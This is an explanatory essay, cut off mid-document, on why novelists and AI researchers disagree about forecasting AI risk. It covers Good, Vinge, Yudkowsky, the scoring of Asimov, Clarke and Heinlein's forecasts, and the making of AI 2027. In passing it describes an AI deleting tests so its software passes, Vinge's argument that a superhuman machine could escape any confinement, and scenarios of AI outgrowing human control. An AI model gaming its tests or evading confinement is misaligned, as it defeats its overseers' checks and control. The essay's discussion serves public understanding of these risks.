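# Novelists and AI risk: why fiction writers doubt researchers' scenarios, and what fiction can add to public understanding

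## Why novelists and AI researchers argue over stories of the future

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now warn the public with stories that begin in the present, move forward by the month or the year, and often end in catastrophe. Many novelists, especially those who write science fiction, consider these stories bad science fiction passed off as research. Many researchers consider fiction a poor guide to what technology will do. The two groups disagree about AI and about who is qualified to describe the future.

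The best-known of these stories is AI 2027, a 2025 account by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, of how AI might outgrow human control within a few years. The US vice president says he has read it. Two later stories are "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a tale of white-collar unemployment from Citrini Research that made share prices dip, and "Europe 2031", by eight people who described themselves as AI researchers, think-tankers and investors. Gizmodo discussed both in its June 2026 article *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, and complained that people in AI keep mistaking fiction for fact.

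The researchers mean their scenarios seriously. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that, on the current path, an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) cited that forecast alongside two safety researchers' public estimates. Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI would end normal life for the reader within a year, through death, enslavement or the collateral damage of war and bioweapons. Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg took no position on whether they are right, but wanted to know why so few outsiders believe them. When Wennerberg raised the matter at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse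 a "science fictional storyline" that flatters the companies' products and draws attention away from their ordinary harms.

Some writers and AI researchers doubt each other's reliability as guides to AI. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that "most fiction is dangerous to learn from" because its writers are not even trying to represent reality correctly.

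The two camps overlap. One of the sharpest critics of AI 2027, Gary Marcus, is himself an AI researcher. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he praises the wish to stir people into action but calls the result "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 first called the scenario "bad fan fiction", then settled on "disguised fan fiction" because the newsletter's writer, who is outside that fandom, could not judge its quality as fan fiction.

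### The terms

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI. That harm could be a translator losing her living, a fraudster cloning a voice, or the extinction that Hubinger has in mind, so two people can both speak of AI risk and mean very different things.

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "the capital of France is", it supplies "Paris", and today's chatbots are built on that ability. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering. When asked about a refund, a chatbot drafts the letter, while an agent logs in to the shop's website, files the claim and checks that the money has arrived.

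Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI for software that passes its tests and the AI deletes the tests, that is a small case of misalignment. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. For example, a model might find a more efficient way to train models, and its successor might then improve on that method.

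Much of the quarrel comes from confusing scenarios with forecasts. A forecast is a claim about the future precise enough for someone to mark it right or wrong later, ideally with a probability, such as "there is a 30% chance that an AI system will run a listed company by 2032". A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how the future might go, which its author offers as plausible but not certain. For example, a laboratory automates its programmers in March, its rivals start calling for regulation in June, and the government intervenes in October. A scenario may contain dozens of forecasts, and the chance that all of them come true is tiny, as Kokotajlo says of AI 2027.

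A scenario also differs from a short story, though people writing one do not always notice the difference. Early in his career, Kokotajlo took part in a workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank, where everyone had to write what they thought the future would be like. He and some others wrote dated timelines. Many of the rest invented a character and described a day in that character's life. He recalls that one wrote about a woman in 2035 chatting to her AI husband.

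### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind most of the catastrophe scenarios has passed back and forth between science and fiction for seventy years. In 1954 the science fiction writer Fredric Brown published "Answer", a one-page story that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* treats as an early expression of present fears. In the story, an engineer solders the last connection between all the "monster" computers in the universe. Someone asks the new machine whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is.

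Five years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good turned the thought into an argument. In a 1959 IBM research lecture, a passage of which Stafforini has put online, he wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". That is a fair description of what the field, decades later, came to call alignment.

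Good developed the argument in talks in 1962 and 1963. The finished paper came out in 1965, when, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. It goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes even the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work.
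2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that humans need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

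The first three steps are close to true by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, that improvements will keep coming and come fast. If each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find, progress could become very slow. Good wrote "unquestionably" but gave no reason in the passage for ruling this out. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is a narrower version of the same reasoning. In it, a machine has to be good at one kind of intellectual work, AI research, and the rest follows from that.

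The mathematician Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though readers who know only the paper's famous lines tend to take him for a prophet of doom. He followed his proviso that the machine be docile with two seldom-quoted sentences, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* gives in full. Good found it curious that the point came up so rarely outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

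### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge belonged to both camps, since he taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the singularity to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He gave the full statement ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, then published a magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used the term to mean the point at which an intelligence greater than human, whether machine or not, changes the world too fast for people to foresee what comes next.

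Vinge saw four ways that greater-than-human intelligence could arise: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that does so, a close enough link between person and machine, or biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better computers, and computers had been improving steadily for decades, so he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, he also gave dates. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still in the future.

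Natural selection solves problems slowly, by trying things out on living creatures. Humans solve them thousands of times faster because they can run the trials in their heads. The next step in the argument is that minds able to run such trials even faster would speed up progress again, and part of that progress would be better minds still. This is Good's loop, with the jump from natural selection to human thought as a precedent.

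Vinge thought people could not stop the development of superhuman machines, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids such advances lets someone else get there first. He also thought people could not confine such a machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do; over years of their own time, they would surely find a way out. He doubted that built-in rules would work either, since rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine weaker than competitors without them. Good had suggested that a docile machine might still serve its makers, but Vinge answered that it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

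Vinge was blunter in the abstract of the original paper, *The Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly after the technology arrives. But he allowed that if nobody managed to automate hardware design, the curves might level off in the early 2000s and the runaway might never start. In 2007 he devoted a talk to what would happen without a runaway.

Unlike Good's paper, Vinge's essay includes a paragraph about his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out specific stories about what technology may do, and Vinge reported that they had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years in the future, but careful extrapolation now led to the unknowable within decades. Even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond that wall.

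Novelists have found ways to write about the Singularity without describing the event itself. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters sit out the crucial period in suspended time and emerge to find humanity gone, apparently into some higher state. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes that writers can also set the event long before the story begins, as Charles Stross did in *Singularity Sky* (2003), or let characters who have stayed recognisably human watch it from outside.

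If nobody can reason about what lies beyond Vinge's wall, then one vision of the aftermath is as good as another, as a reviewer observed in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*. That is awkward for both sides of the dispute, since neither novelists nor researchers would have special insight there. But anyone can check for the symptoms Vinge expected before the wall, such as automation moving into higher and higher-level jobs.

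### A split among the writers

Science fiction writers have never agreed about the singularity. In 2010 Vinge discussed it on a panel at Boskone, a Boston science fiction convention, with fellow novelists Stross, Alastair Reynolds and Karl Schroeder. Stross and Schroeder each set out different doubts about it elsewhere within a few years.

Stross told AFP that his novel *Accelerando* (2005), which follows a family through a singularity, drew on the Extropians, a mailing list where technologists discussed self-improving AI and freezing the dead. He believes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil "strip-mined" the same conversations for his books predicting the singularity. If so, the novel and Kurzweil's confident predictions drew on the same emails. Stross now likens these beliefs to a reinvented religion, but in 2012 he was milder. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb,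 2012), an online discussion of a comic novel that Stross and Doctorow had written together, he called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought that uploading everyone to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool". Doctorow said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters.

The comic novel was *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and its title has become the standard jibe against the singularity. In some Christian teaching, the Rapture is the moment when God takes the faithful up to heaven, and the phrase mocks engineers who expect to live for ever as software for waiting for the same thing. Most accounts credit Ken MacLeod, and both the encyclopedia and the *Los Angeles Review of Books* trace the phrase to his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where the wording is "the Rapture for nerds". In that novel a character says it as a sneer, but the Rapture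 it mocks does happen. MacLeod probably did not invent the phrase. Stross recalled in the 2012 discussion that MacLeod says he picked it up elsewhere, but Stross could not remember where.

Schroeder gave his view in a 2013 survey, in which Kristin Centorcelli of the website SF Signal asked a group of writers whether AI threatened humanity. Gizmodo's *Science fiction authors decide* reported with some surprise that most were dismissive. Schroeder argued that the worriers had forgotten about artificial desire. He said a machine wants only what its designers make it want, so a self-interested one is "a completely avoidable design failure". Wesley Chu pointed to the flying cars that futurists had promised since the 1920s. Neal Asher asked what a vast intellect could do if it could not pick up a screwdriver.

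James K. Decker disagreed with them. He suggested that a machine ordered to maximise human happiness might keep everyone immobile on a feeding tube, with a current running to the pleasure centres of the brain. This example answers Schroeder better than a robot uprising would, because Decker's machine has the desire its designers gave it. Schroeder may be right that such a failure is avoidable, and alignment researchers are trying to find out how to avoid it.

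### Three questions in one quarrel

People who argue about stories of the future are often debating three questions at once: whether writers predict well, whether the researchers' scenarios are sound, and whether fiction helps the public think. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Measuring how well writers predict would mean collecting their predictions, with dates, and counting how many came true. Doctorow thinks science fiction writers are lousy at predicting the future, and in an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), he defended them as critics instead. A novelist who predicts badly can still find a flaw in someone else's scenario. Bad predictions by novelists also don't make researchers any better at predicting, and Chu's remark about flying cars was a complaint about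 futurists.

A scenario's soundness depends on its steps and the evidence for each. Ball's distrust of insiders and Marx's suspicion of hype are reasons to check those steps more carefully, but they don't replace the checking. Calling a scenario "science fiction" describes its form, and Good's argument would be just as strong or weak if Brown had given it to a character. Marcus's charge that AI 2027 uses narrative technique where it should use forecasting is more useful, because readers can check it against the text.

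Whether fiction helps the public think depends only partly on its accuracy. For Doctorow, the point of good science fiction is to ask "who the gadgets do things for and who the gadgets do things to". A story could get every date and device wrong and still teach readers to ask that. So Kokotajlo can be right that fiction misleads people about what will happen even if Doctorow is right that it sharpens their judgement of who gains.

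*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the journal *SFRA Review*, describes Doctorow's view as close to orthodoxy among scholars of the genre, but departs from it by asking whether science fiction is sometimes an especially bad place to think critically about AI. Some novelists have begun to wonder too. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), a conversation with fellow writer Ted Chiang, Charlie Jane Anders admits to struggling with the ethics of inventing conscious machines at all, now that readers take every one of them as a comment on ChatGPT.

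## How far to trust a science fiction writer's forecast

Many science fiction writers agree that they are poor forecasters. Doctorow calls his colleagues lousy at prediction, and even Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* concedes that few of them consider themselves futurologists. They give different reasons, some much better than others, and most apply more to novels than to what novelists write in essays or tell interviewers.

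### The writers' own disclaimers

The plainest reason to be cautious about a science fiction writer's forecast is that the writer is paid to entertain. Charles Stross writes in Scientific American that he and his colleagues are entertainers with a living to earn and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". His essay, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They ...*, is mainly about rich men who treat novels as instructions. Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, told the science magazine Nautilus that he writes "solely to entertain".

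Motive is weak evidence about accuracy, though. Weir's readers enjoy correct science, so he has a commercial reason to get it right. Stross's disclaimer also fits badly with his own practice, which includes a sensible forecasting method. In a 2017 talk, he introduced himself as a man whose job is to "tell lies for money", then described a recipe for setting a novel ten years ahead that had "worked eerily well". It assumes that about 90% of that future is already here, in the form of buildings, half the cars and most of the adults. Another 9% follows from physical limits and the chip makers' published plans, and nobody sees the last 1% coming. By 2017 he thought the proportions had moved to about 80, 15 and 5.

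Stross also says in the essay that science fiction authors recycle what earlier authors wrote because their audience has learned to expect it. He compares the genre to a large language model trained on the output of older models. If he is right, ten novels in which an AI rebels are not ten independent opinions that AI will rebel, because they may all repeat the same old opinion.

Lois McMaster Bujold, who wrote the Vorkosigan Saga, told Nautilus that fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving", and that few people have both skills. Her objection is more useful than Stross's because readers can use it to predict which way a novelist's forecast will be wrong. Novelists will usually choose to write about an AI project that nobody stops over one that a competent committee stops in time. The number of catastrophes in fiction is therefore very weak evidence about the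 chance of a real one.

Ursula K. Le Guin rejected the idea that novels forecast. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote in a 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her 1969 novel about a planet whose people have no fixed sex. People often suppose that science fiction extends a present trend. Le Guin likened that method to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people, where the result is nearly always cancer. Her own book was a thought experiment. She was saying that humans, seen in a certain light, are already androgynous, not that they would one day become so.

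N. K. Jemisin, the author of *The Fifth Season*, agrees that science fiction writers work through whatever troubles them in the present. She told Nautilus that old science fiction got some technologies right but missed how people would use and break them, and she doubts that a writer deserves to be called visionary for getting "one small thing right". In the same interview, she credits Octavia Butler with foreseeing America's slide towards Christian nationalism thirty years ago. She also suggests that writers from marginalised groups have made some of the best predictions, which may well be true, though she names only predictions that succeeded.

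If Le Guin is right, nobody should judge a novel by how accurately it predicts the future, because its setting is not a claim about what will happen. To find out what a novelist expects, readers have to turn to the novelist's essays and interviews.

### Fictional evidence

The most thorough argument against learning about the future from stories came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. Yudkowsky (2007) set out the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he complains that more than half the time he mentioned advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

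Yudkowsky first argues that the need to entertain biases stories. He takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that nobody makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although that may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. A careful viewer could allow for this bias, but Yudkowsky thinks that would not be enough, because stories cannot express probabilities. Even if a character is ignorant, the author cannot write "I don't know" and has to choose a single version of the future, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities, with a hero who is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45% when he boards an alien spacecraft.

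All those choices then go under one short name, such as *The Matrix*, which makes dozens of guesses feel like a single idea. (This is close to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that contains it.) Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed in bits, where each bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Singling out one future among 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits. The first 98 leave four candidates, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach a shortlist. A person who starts by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has put one candidate on the shortlist without any of that evidence.

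*The Matrix* also determines which questions people ask. It brings to mind two armies and a long struggle, so people ask who would win, rather than how many kinds of artificial mind are possible or how much depends on how the first ones start out. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and choosing either would have meant accepting that it would resemble one of the two films.

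Viewers recall the *Terminator* films as if the events had happened somewhere else, even though they don't believe them. Yudkowsky points out that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. Yet people ask "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in an argument, just as they might cite the fall of some Italian city-state. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction the same way. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence, and had cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has such a link and does not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character did not exist.

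The essay still gives some weight to fiction. If Vinge gave the character modest powers because he expected such links to do little, that choice deserves as much weight as his opinion. A character's argument can also be a good one, as long as someone examines it outside the story. But the story can't serve as a real example of what it depicts.

This warning comes from the side of the dispute that now publishes scenarios. Kokotajlo's complaint that novelists are not trying to represent reality matches only the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. AI 2027 does try to represent reality, but the later steps apply whatever an author intends. It too follows one sequence of events at a time and has a short name, and people who have read it now ask whether the future will be "like AI 2027".

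### Famous hits and forgotten misses

The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) shows how writers gain a reputation for foresight. It credits Clarke with predicting the iPad, Asimov with predicting online education and Douglas Adams with predicting ebooks, and refers to a "formidable track record". It also credits Ray Bradbury with predicting that humans would reach Mars, though it notes that only robots have got there so far. A list like this would look just as formidable if each author had made a thousand other forecasts that all failed.

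A science fiction writer's failed predictions are remembered mainly when the writer talks about them. Asimov liked to recall his short story "Everest", in which he predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain. It was published after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the summit. Big Issue reports that he denied having any ability to predict the future.

An invented example shows how much the missing forecasts matter. Suppose a novelist makes 100 checkable forecasts over a career. Ten come true and become famous, and the other 90 fail and are forgotten. A researcher then collects 100 forecasts on the same subjects, over the same number of years, from popular magazines of the time, and finds that eight came true.

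| Forecasts counted | Number | Came true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novelist's famous hits | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| The novelist's full list | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| The magazines' forecasts | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The magazines' 8% is the base rate, the share of such forecasts that come true when the forecasters have no special claim to foresight. The novelist's ten hits in 100 are only two more than that rate predicts, a difference that means little. Someone whose forecasts each had an 8% chance of coming true would get ten or more right about 28% of the time by luck. If the magazines had managed only two hits in 100, the novelist's ten would be extraordinary, since luck would produce ten or more less than once in 10,000 attempts. A score of 10% can therefore reflect luck or real insight, and readers can't tell which from the novelist's list alone.

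### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research to do a count of this kind for three real writers. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three" and looked up their names, which were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

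Leech and Yagudin left the novels out, which answers Le Guin's objection. They gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them with software and by eye for statements about the future, keeping only those related to technology. With contractors' help, they gave each statement two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Most statements had no target date, so Leech and Yagudin usually assumed the average time span of the same author's dated forecasts.

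Karnofsky then scored the forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead. Each score is the share of forecasts that were right, excluding the ambiguous ones. The column below on economic and cultural effects comes from subtracting his technology figures from his totals.

| Author | Right / wrong / ambiguous | Share right | What technology could do | Its economic and cultural effects | Difficult forecasts (4 or 5) |
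|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected cars to float a foot or two above the ground. Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein made outlandish forecasts about space travel, and some of his correct forecasts were easy ones, such as that there would be no time travel. Only one of his 17 difficult forecasts with a clear result came true.

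Karnofsky concluded that the three were collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He had a stake in the answer, because he was defending his view that AI could make this the most important century in history against readers who think nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He also rounded generously, calling Asimov's 44% "about half". Counting the ambiguous forecasts as misses lowers the scores to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

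Arb's marking is debatable. Arb gave Clarke full marks for saying that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots, while noting that the remark is "almost too vague to mean anything". It also gave him full marks for 3D printing, although the machine he imagined would arrange matter "from the atoms upwards", which 3D printers do not do. But it gave him none for saying that the time will "certainly come" when surgeons operate on patients a world away; the marker found such operations "rare and dodgy". Clarke gave no date, so this forecast cannot yet have failed, but Arb's file gives it a date of 1997.

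Marking forecasts right or wrong also treats one that comes true late the same as one that never does. In 1986 Clarke forecast that by 2019 AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", which Arb marked as ambiguous. He added that computers able to program computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain, which Arb marked as wrong. AI agents now write a great deal of software, and someone marking both forecasts today would probably rate them more favorably.

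Someone else might mark the forecasts differently. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes using AI models to repeat the exercise on a single article by Asimov. The model matched ten of Arb's 14 forecasts and gave seven of those ten the same mark. Even this overstates the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's marks closer to Arb's.

The choice of authors may also have raised the scores. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein kept their reputations for decades, and readers may have kept reading the writers whose predictions held up best. A typical science fiction novelist of the 1950s might have scored lower.

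The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a base rate, since nobody scored a comparable list of forecasts from the magazines of the time. Karnofsky admits that he had no clear benchmark and had to judge by how hard the forecasts looked. The nearest comparison is with professional futurists. Muehlhauser (2016) examined a celebrated example, the 1967 book *The Year 2000* by the strategists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Assessors judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate, although Muehlhauser thought that Kahn and Wiener had written as if they were 90 to 95% sure. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2019 did worse, with almost three false or weakly false forecasts for every true or weakly true one. These lists differ too much in difficulty to be ranked, but they give no reason to think that the novelists did worse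 than the professionals.

All three novelists were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how economies and cultures would respond. This counts against the common belief that novelists understand people better than technology. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) found the same weakness in a single article. Besides correct and incorrect predictions, it listed things engineers could build but people had not wanted or paid for, such as moving pavements in city centres, glowing walls in place of windows, and colonies on the Moon.

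A newer example is who distrusts AI. *Justice for Dr. Pulaski* (ADH, 2026), an essay named after a *Star Trek* doctor who refuses to treat an android as a person, claims that in a typical novel from the 1970s to the 2000s, older and more conservative characters distrusted thinking machines and progressives defended them. In the United States, it says, the sides are now closer to the reverse. This is ADH's impression, not a count of novels. The essay also exempts today's science fiction authors, whom it considers lucid critics of the technology industry. Jemisin would add that some of the old authors could hardly imagine women as complex people, so their record of predicting social change may reflect their own limits more than those of novelists in general.

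### Experts do badly too

Defenders of the novelists can reply that experts also have a poor record. Shahar Avin, who studies risks to humanity as a whole, partly supports them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares fiction, books by experts in a single field and various group exercises as sources of ideas about where AI is going.

Fiction allows the freest imagination and is open to almost anyone. Avin blames its weaknesses on the need to entertain, the narrow range of voices that reach a large audience, and the fact that nobody holds authors to account when they mislead. Writers also face pressure to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to film or describe than an algorithm. Neal Asher's remark about the screwdriver is an example of this habit, since software that can send email and move money can hire someone who has a screwdriver.

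Experts risk their reputations, so their arguments tend to be good. Their predictions still "tend to fare poorly", in Avin's words, because each discipline covers only part of the subject, trends change or stop, and experts have few chances to check their judgement against results. When experts disagree in public, the audience may give up on the question, and interested parties can exploit that.

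Groups can correct for some of this. A survey of experts evens out individual quirks, but it does not record the reasons for their beliefs, and they could all be wrong in the same way. Workshops that mix disciplines cover more, though the result depends on who takes part, and participants can slide into groupthink. Avin prefers role-play, in which experts and others take parts and work through a scenario together. He has a stake in it because he helped develop an AI role-play called Intelligence Rising. He does not claim that the players predict better than anyone else. He thinks no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, and that the purpose of using several is to widen the range of futures people prepare for.

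This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses novelists and then trusts experts because of their job titles. But it doesn't improve a novelist's own forecasting record, and experts usually provide more that others can check. Karnofsky emphasizes this difference. His impression is that the Big Three were mostly guessing off the cuff, while recent forecasts about AI draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. The extra work should help, but only a track record can show how much, and it is too early to check many of those forecasts.

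### A checklist for one writer's claim

Two claims from Stross's 2017 talk are good practice for judging a writer's forecasts. He predicted that by 2027 phones using 4G would be everywhere, with 5G for heavy use and a satellite connection as a fallback for those who paid. He also said that he saw little evidence of "human-like, self-directed" AI arriving "any time now", and that hardly anyone wanted it.

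1. Did the writer assert it, or only put it in a story? Stross made both claims in his own voice, so they count. The plot of *Accelerando* does not.
2. Could anyone mark it wrong? The phone forecast has a date and a list of features, and it looks right with a few weeks to go. The AI forecast has no date. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves have made "self-directed" look mistaken, but "human-like" is loose enough to defend for years.
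3. How hard was it at the time? Phone companies had already published their plans for 5G, so this hit shows that Stross did his homework. It is not evidence of unusual foresight.
4. Were the facts behind it true when the writer spoke? DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build general AI in 2017, so plenty of people did want it.
5. Where are the misses? Anyone who quotes a writer's hits should look for the full list first. If nobody has compiled one, the writer's record is unknown, however famous the hits are.
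6. How often do claims of this kind come true? Forecasts that a technology will arrive by a certain year, for instance, tend to be too early, whoever makes them.
7. Is the claim about a machine or about how people will respond to it? Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all less reliable on people.
8. What would the writer like to be true? Novelists lean towards drama, but Stross's AI forecast leans the other way. His dislike of the singularity as a creed may have made him too sure that nothing was coming.
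9. Would the reasoning convince anyone if a stranger had offered it? If it would, the writer's fame adds little. If it would not, ten famous hits on other subjects are no reason to accept it.

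## How to read a scenario written by AI researchers

A scenario is harder to judge than a single forecast because its authors join hundreds of forecasts into a story, and a good story can keep a reader from noticing the weak forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, is useful to practise on because critics have attacked it from several directions and its authors track the accuracy of their own predictions.

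### The making of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He began in the present, wrote down his best guess for the next year, then took that guess as given and went on to the year after. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

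He had predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, an American fight to keep advanced chips from China, and AI systems that reach better answers by first writing notes to themselves, a method engineers now call chain of thought. He expected the chip fight in 2024, but it began in 2022. He told Collier that he had asked what people could obviously do next with the technology they already had, and that he got lucky with the exact years.

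Kokotajlo's worst miss was about politics. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong, and isn't sure why. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, but hadn't worked out the cost of processing the images or how little revenue it would bring in. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were also better at predicting machines than at predicting what people do with them. But Kokotajlo did not always exaggerate the social effects. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, and the real number passed a billion.

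The continuation promised in the 2021 essay did not appear for years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The team spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, then brought in Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, to turn them into a narrative. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the result as "rigorously researched science fiction". Alexander's co-authors credit him with the fun parts and themselves with the boring ones. Readers therefore can't always tell whether a vivid detail came from Alexander or from the forecasters.

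The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. Its most important date is March 2027, when a company in the story builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best human engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* bases this date largely on measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then uses those times to measure the length of task an AI can complete reliably, which it calls the AI's time horizon. The time horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person years.

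For each later milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. In the story, an AI better than any human at AI research arrives in August 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. A forecasting group, FutureSearch, supplied independent estimates of the timeline, the speed of the later steps and company revenues.

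The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group acts out a crisis. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, an exercise takes four hours and works for eight to 14 people. Players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Most exercises end in superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. Some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

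Every exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company already has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The results therefore can't support the claim that such a coder will exist by then. They are evidence about what informed people might do if it did, though the participants played for an afternoon under rules the forecasters devised.

More than 100 people commented on the drafts. The acknowledgements include Shlegeris, Karnofsky and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who recommended the scenario to readers, but also Gary Marcus, who later called it a work of fiction. A long list of reviewers shows that the authors sought criticism, but not that the reviewers agreed with the result.

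### The plot and its two endings

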